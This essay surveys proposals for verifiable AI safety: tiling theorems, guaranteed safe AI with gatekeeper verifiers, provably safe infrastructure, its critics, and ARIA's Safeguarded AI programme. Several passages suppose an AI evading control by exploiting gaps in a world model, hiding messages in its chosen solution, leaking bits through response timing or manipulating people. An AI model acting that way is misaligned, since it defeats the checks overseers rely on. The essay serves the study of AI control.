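Demski and colleagues try to extend trust to decisions. In their definition, one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify it, given the chance. They study agents that maximise expected utility under updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete plan for every situation at once. They prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its rewards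 depend only on what it does and not on how it is built. Rewriting itself would achieve nothing that it couldn't also achieve by including the same behaviour in its plan.

They don't find this very satisfying, because a real agent can't plan for everything in advance. In a second version, the agent decides one situation at a time, but it may then fail to coordinate with itself. In their example, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, has its memory of the choice erased, and chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for a mixture. If q is the probability it gives to pressing red the other time, red is worth 5q and green is worth 10(1 − q), so it will press red whenever q is above two-thirds. It can end up with $5 instead of $10, and an agent that noticed this weakness would have a reason to change itself.

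To prove that the second kind of agent trusts itself, Demski and colleagues first assume that such coordination failures don't happen. They admit this amounts to a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good, and they then look for weaker assumptions. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, allows the agent to be slightly wrong about its future choices and shows that this error passes into the final result without growing. The agent's trust in itself becomes secure only if learning reduces the error to zero, and no one has yet proved that it does.

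Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches and say that tiling theorems are still far from yielding significant practical advice. Even a finished theorem would show only that an agent would not choose to change itself. A fault or an attacker could still change it, and the goals it kept could be bad. To use the theorem for a trained network, developers would also have to show that the network makes its decisions in the way the theorem assumes.

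## Can a system's actions be guaranteed safe without verifying its values?

A hospital that can't prove anything about its AGI's goals can still check the AGI's orders. A separate program, the gatekeeper, would block any order that it couldn't prove safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues call designs that work this way "guaranteed safe AI." These designs don't require anyone to verify a huge neural network or write down everything people value. But a proof that an order is safe has to cover its effects on the patient, so it needs a mathematical description of the relevant part of the world.

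### World model, specification and verifier

The design has three parts besides the AI, which can itself remain a black box. The world model predicts what would happen if the AI took a given action. The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier uses both to produce a proof, or a bound on the risk, that other people can check.

A world model lets the gatekeeper catch harms that no single order reveals. The dose filter described earlier could approve five doses that are each within the limit but poisonous together. Suppose a patient takes d milligrams of a drug every day, and a fraction r of whatever is in the body remains there a day later. The amount in the body just after each dose climbs towards

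d / (1 − r)

Suppose the specification is that this amount must never exceed 20 milligrams. If r is 0.35, the largest safe daily dose is 13 milligrams. But people's kidneys differ, and in a patient whose r is 0.5, the same dose would build up to 26 milligrams.

A careful world model therefore uses a range for r, such as 0.2 to 0.5, rather than a single value. The verifier would have to show that the dose is safe for every value in that range. The largest dose that passes is 10 milligrams.

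The formal definition that Dalrymple and colleagues give allows for this. An ordinary simulation supplies one set of odds for what happens next, but their world model can supply many. Write M for the set of models that the verifier has to consider, m for any one of them, and ε for the largest acceptable risk. The guarantee is that

for every m in M, P_m(the system violates the specification) ≤ ε

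P_m is the probability according to model m. The limit applies to each model separately, so a low risk estimate from one model can't offset a high estimate from another.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. If the model of the pharmacy allows patients to take double doses as often as they like, the largest dose the verifier can approve falls from 10 milligrams to 5. The guarantee then covers more patients, but 5 milligrams may be too little to treat anyone. Allowing for fewer behaviors would let the verifier approve more useful actions, but the model might then leave out things people actually do.

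A world model might be easier to check than a trained network because a description of a task can be much simpler than the skill of doing it well. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody has fully explained how a strong chess program chooses its moves. The comparison is less encouraging for medicine, where nobody knows the equivalent rules.

The specification also has to be one that a system can satisfy completely, such as "Keep the risk of serious harm below this figure". Once the AI has met that limit, it has no reason to reduce the risk further, which removes some of the optimisation pressure that makes small errors in an objective dangerous. "Cure as many patients as possible" wouldn't qualify, because there is always more to gain.

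### How strong could each part be?

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Bottom of the scale | An intermediate level | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification covers every possible world |
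| Safety specification | 0: none | 4: a logical formula that relies on neural networks to recognise some human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

Both ends of the first scale have no world model. Level 5 needs none because the property holds whatever the world is like. For example, "this program releases no order without the judge's approval" can be true in any hospital. Few properties that people care about are like this. Whether an order harms a patient, for instance, depends on the patient.

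The proposals at the levels in between differ widely. For world models, level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 2, a learning system generates models of cause and effect, and people test whether it gives enough weight to those in the scientific literature. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. For specifications, level 2 is a document in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets. The constitutions that AI companies now publish fit this description. Level 3 is a handwritten formula for a limited property, such as a dose limit, and level 6 is one for safety in general.

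Levels 1 to 5 for the verifier are increasingly thorough kinds of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees require at least level 8, at which the verifier can stop after a finite time and report how much it has left unchecked. Level 9 gives a sound bound on the chance of failure. They consider that sufficient for a formal proof, even if nobody can read the proof, because people can rely on a small proof checker.

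Engineers can mix levels in one system, describing a sensor very rigorously and a hospital ward only roughly. But a high level in one part doesn't make up for a low level in another. For example, a level 10 verifier combined with a level 1 world model would produce a short, readable proof about a simulator that nobody understands.

### What is a one-in-a-million guarantee worth?

Suppose a verifier proves that the hospital's AGI has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm in a year. Testing could hardly support such a figure, because even 95 per cent confidence would require about three million hospitals to run the same system for a year without any serious harm.

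The proof applies to the real hospital only if the hospital behaves like one of the models in M, the specification includes every serious harm, and the verifier hasn't made a mistake. Allowing for each of these to fail gives

real risk ≤ ε + P(world model wrong) + P(specification wrong) + P(verifier wrong)

The bound holds even if the failures are related, because counting an overlap twice can only raise it. Suppose the world model has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the specification has a 1 per cent chance of omitting a harm, and the chance of a faulty verifier is negligible. With ε at one in a million, the bound is 3.0001 per cent, about 30,000 times the figure in the proof.

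A proof that reduced ε to one in a billion would still leave the bound at about 3 per cent. Evidence that halved the 2 per cent doubt about the world model would reduce the bound to 2 per cent. The original estimates of 2 per cent and 1 per cent are judgements that no verifier can check.

The real risk may be well below 3 per cent, because errors in the model do no damage if they concern only actions that the AI never takes. Whether the AI takes those actions depends partly on its values. If it aims to dispense as many pills as possible, the gatekeeper will block the plans whose harm the model predicts. The AI's best remaining plans may be ones whose harm the model fails to predict. An AI that shared the hospital's aims would have no reason to prefer those plans. So the AI's values affect the risk that the proof doesn't cover, even though the proof itself doesn't depend on them.

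Dalrymple and colleagues say that a guarantee should reflect doubt about the model, and they give a simple rule for doing so. If the model has at most a chance q of being wrong at each step, and the proof covers n steps, then the system will meet the specification with probability at least

(1 − q)^n

If q is one in a million and the AGI makes a decision every minute, this is 99.9 per cent for a day but only 59 per cent for a year. That is a reason to approve an AI for short periods and verify it again before each renewal, as they suggest. Renewing the approval 365 times doesn't by itself improve the figure for the year, but it helps if somebody uses each interval to find and correct errors in the model.

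They would therefore also monitor the system while it runs and compare what happens with the model's predictions. If a patient's blood tests showed far more of the drug than the model allowed for, a simpler backup system would take over. However, the rule assumes that errors occur by chance, and an AI looking for them could find one much sooner.

### Is proof the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro, who both worked with Dalrymple, had already made a much stronger claim. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they argue that proof is "the only path to controllable AGI". They explicitly call for a security mindset and want designs that stay safe even if an AGI is hostile.

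Tegmark and Omohundro would build proof checks into machines throughout society's infrastructure. Computer chips would run only programs that carry a proof that they meet the chip's rules, an idea known as proof-carrying code. Drones, factories and laboratory machines would not act without a similar proof. People would write the specifications with help from AI, and AI would write most of the code and proofs. The finished systems would generally be ordinary programs. AI would produce them by extracting what neural networks had learned, since Tegmark and Omohundro consider the networks themselves too messy to verify.

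Their argument starts from the fact that even the most intelligent system can't prove a false theorem or do anything provably impossible. But a proof of impossibility applies to the physical world only as far as its model matches that world. Arbital's password machine also had a valid proof, but a timing attack could still reveal the password.

An AGI could be under control without anyone having proved it. Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AGIs will very likely find a weakness and exploit it, but the lack of a proof doesn't imply a weakness. The seL4 kernel was as secure the day before its developers finished their proof as it was the day after, if they changed no code in between. The proof gave people a good reason to trust the kernel, and proof may be the only way to be nearly certain that an AGI is under control.

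Supporters of requiring mathematical proof that an AI system is safe compare this to the rules for new drugs, which a company must show to be safe before selling them. But regulators accept evidence from clinical trials, which test a drug on only a sample of people. Drug regulation is therefore a weak precedent for requiring mathematical proof, though it does support making developers demonstrate safety.

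### What would a "provably safe" DNA machine prove?

Tegmark and Omohundro's main example is a terrorist group that uses an AGI to design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA, and spreads the virus with drones. They want provably safe infrastructure to stop the attack at every stage. The AI that designs molecules would produce only designs that were provably safe for humans, and the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each need a proof of safety before running.

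In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds told AI safety researchers that checking whether DNA is safe for people would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He isn't hostile to formal methods. He maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool for testing programs against general properties, and the group that drafted the paper on guaranteed safe AI offered him co-authorship.

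Another critic, Andrew Dickson, wrote in 2024 that nobody should expect provably safe DNA synthesis machines. He argued that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect someone would require simulating the whole body. Even if that were possible, the proof would describe a particular machine design, and a buyer would have no simple way of knowing whether their machine matched it.

Nora Ammann, who also worked on the Dalrymple paper, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that safety doesn't require a precise prediction. She wants a "sound overapproximation", a model that may be vague but never excludes what actually happens. To show that a virus can't infect people, she would check whether any pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. If none could, the machine would make the DNA. The check would also reject some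 useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells to work.

This is a much smaller task than simulating a body, but it supports a narrower claim. A virus might need two proteins acting together, which a check of single pairs could miss. DNA that isn't from a virus can also be dangerous, for instance if it contains the gene for a toxin. Each gap would need its own argument, and until somebody had supplied those arguments, the 1 per cent chance of an omitted harm in the earlier sum would be optimistic.

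Omohundro gave a different answer in the discussion below Ammann's post. He said that he and Tegmark had never meant a machine to work out which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. This is hard to reconcile with their paper, which asks for designs that are provably safe for humans. But it is a better proposal, and it follows Yudkowsky's advice to list what an AGI may do instead of what it may not. Existing methods could produce such a proof, although the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe. Researchers who want to make a new sequence would have to wait for approval.

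Dalrymple and colleagues mention a third version, a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. It would interfere less with research, but it wouldn't stop the terrorists in the example, because their virus is new.

Ammann suggests using tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a proof to one system, to establish which machine the proof describes. These methods help only if the hardware is sound, so somebody has to inspect how it was made.

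### Do guarantees about models tell us about the world?

Dickson objects more generally that a proof can only be about symbols. Engineers formally verified the software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. They proved that bugs in the code wouldn't make it fail, but not that the lander would reach the ground safely. He would accept formal models as a source of rough estimates, but he thinks advocates promise failure rates of zero.

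Ammann says Dickson misreads the proposal. A proof can show that two parts of a machine never run at once, or that the chance of overheating is at most 1 per cent. A weaker kind of proof shows that an estimate would become correct if the computer ran for long enough, though it may be wrong when the computer is stopped. None of these proofs requires a failure rate of zero. Her reply fits Dalrymple's paper well, but Tegmark and Omohundro wrote about AGIs that can't do what is provably impossible, so Dickson had some reason for his reading.

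The history of bridges supports parts of both positions. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of engineering later cut failures to less than 0.4 per cent a decade. This shows that mathematical models of the physical world can make people much safer. But bridge engineers calculate loads and leave a margin for error, which is closer to the estimates Dickson accepts than to a proof that the bridge will stand.

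Dickson also thinks that any guarantees would cover only short periods. Ammann replies that short guarantees can be enough if there is a reliable backup. In a design called black-box simplex, a capable but untrusted controller runs the system while a simple controller stands by. The verifier only has to look a couple of steps ahead and confirm that the simple controller could still recover the situation, not show that the capable one is safe forever. If it can't confirm this, the simple controller takes over at once.

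This works well for a drone that is drifting off course. It is less useful in a pharmacy, because a backup can't recover a patient who has already taken a lethal dose. The world model would have to count such a dose as unrecoverable, so the verifier would need the same knowledge of medicine as before.

Hatfield-Dodds says that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to convince him that the model matches reality. He would prefer that people spent the time listing possible dangers and arguing directly about whether each could happen. Dalrymple and colleagues answer such objections by pointing out that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so outsiders can dispute them. Yudkowsky sees the same benefit in writing down a safety-story, and it doesn't require a proof.

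They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then accurate models of the world must be possible. But the AI needs to understand only enough to make one harmful plan work, while the gatekeeper's model has to be right about every plan it approves. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in its weights in a form no one can audit.

Hatfield-Dodds's objection about model weights is weaker here. He said that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that guaranteed safe AI tries to prove things about the actions such a model proposes and their effects in the world model, not about the language model itself.

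Hatfield-Dodds and Omohundro disagree more sharply about whether verified tools could replace general AI. Omohundro thinks people can get any solution they need from an AI that accepts only formal problems and returns answers with proofs. Hatfield-Dodds expects handwritten or verified programs to perform worse than machine learning at the things machine learning does best. He also doubts that a tool would remain a tool, because a user could turn it into an agent with a few lines of code that repeatedly query it for the best next action and carry that action out. A gatekeeper could check each action, but only if the user couldn't bypass it. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want the rules built into the hardware, which would require nearly every maker of powerful chips to take part.

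In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a working demonstration. He accused its advocates of using closed, well-understood settings to argue that it is feasible, and general AI to argue that it is important. Another participant thought "vaporware" was unfair, since the paper was less than a year old and several projects had funding. Hatfield-Dodds also said that monitoring for errors would be pointless if there were a guarantee. That is too strong, because a guarantee holds only while the model behind it is accurate, and monitoring tests whether it still is.

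### Can a world model include human psychology?

Ammann limits the approach to areas that science understands well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it suits chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. She aims to get useful work out of the AI, not to give it good goals. The AI may be too dangerous to deal with directly, partly because it could understand and exploit human psychology.

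A critic in the discussion asked how anyone could build a sound model of psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. The critic also asked what share of valuable work would be left if the answer was to use such systems only for tasks whose solutions can be formally checked.

Ammann's post gives a partial answer. An AI might hide a message in its solution, for example by choosing among a thousand equally good schedules. To prevent this, she would ask for a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that solution or decline, so it could communicate at most one bit.

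The hospital could ask for the cheapest weekly order that meets every patient's needs, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, so that only one order would qualify. But proving that no cheaper order exists may be far harder than proving that one order is safe. Ammann would accept a limited choice of solutions if uniqueness is too hard to prove.

Another participant proposed adding a model of psychology in which nobody can manipulate a person with fewer than N bits of information, and letting people use the AI at most N times. This avoids any theory of how persuasion works, but it permits very little use of the AI, because even twenty one-bit answers let it select one of about a million messages. The participant admitted that nobody knows a safe value for N, and that an AI could leak more information by varying how long it takes to answer. The model would also have to cover drugs, illness and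 anything else in the physical world that can affect a mind.

This is a coherent way to use an untrusted AI on problems that have one checkable answer. It would exclude most current uses of AI, since even a short paragraph of advice contains hundreds of bits. An AGI that talks to patients or staff would need a different safety argument, much of which would have to be about what the AGI is trying to do.

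### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest practical test of these ideas has been a British government programme. In 2023 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) published Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, which proposed combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs. ARIA then launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple directed.

The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields with mathematical guarantees. The political aim was to help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. One part of the programme would develop the modelling and proof tools, a second would train AI to use them, and a third would apply them. For instance, University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes a team that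 planned to model business processes as networks of probabilities and check AI systems that manage them against safety benchmarks.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the next stage of the training work shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial AI had improved faster than he expected. He thought ordinary models would soon have many of the abilities the programme had planned to fund, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved this work's £18 million budget to the tools.

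Dickson had accepted that better AI would probably help with writing proofs, but he doubted it would help much with models and specifications before it was too late. ARIA based its decision on a forecast of what AI would soon be able to do, so the decision doesn't settle whether his doubt was right.

The second change was a retreat from the political aim. In May 2026 Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, an updated plan for the programme she now directs, that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had "become less likely". The programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. This is evidence about governments and companies, not about whether a gatekeeper would work. Still, it matters because it comes from one of the idea's main defenders, and because gatekeepers can't protect anyone from an AI whose developer doesn't use one.

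The programme now starts with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the Internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. HACMS had shown that verified software could withstand professional hackers, and ARIA hopes that AI will make such work much cheaper.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, invites teams to build software components ready for real use, with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties. The teams work in eight-week stages and must state their assumptions and which attacks the proofs cover. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a funding notice, offers each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million. A separate team will use AI tools to attack what the funded teams build. The notice set the next deadline for proposals at 31 October 2026.

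The plan looks realistic. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove security properties of parts of the Signal messaging protocol in four weeks. But ARIA has moved its first demonstrations to software, where the critics already agreed that formal proof works. A verified firewall would provide little evidence about whether anyone can model a hospital well enough to approve an AGI's orders.

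People discussing Ammann's post disagreed about whether better software security counts as AI safety. One said it would be welcome but wasn't really a plan for making AI safe. Another replied that a company can't control a powerful AI if a hostile state can steal it. The attack on Hugging Face is another reason to want better security, because verified software would give AI agents like those in the attack fewer ways to break in, whatever their goals.

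Ammann still expects the programme, which ends in late 2027, to move on to physical systems (energy, transport and medical devices) as the tools improve. Some systems would combine an AI controller with a monitor and a backup, and the proof would cover all three together. She also wants specifications that compare the risk of an action with the risk of doing nothing. A hospital would need such specifications because some patients will die whatever the AGI orders.

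Ammann's plan lists the alignment of AI models among its open questions. The programme relies on AI agents to help write the models, specifications and proofs. A proof checker will catch a false proof, but people have to notice if an agent has left a drug interaction out of the world model or a harm out of the specification. Ammann wants human experts to audit both, and she acknowledges that how much work they can hand over to AI "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are".
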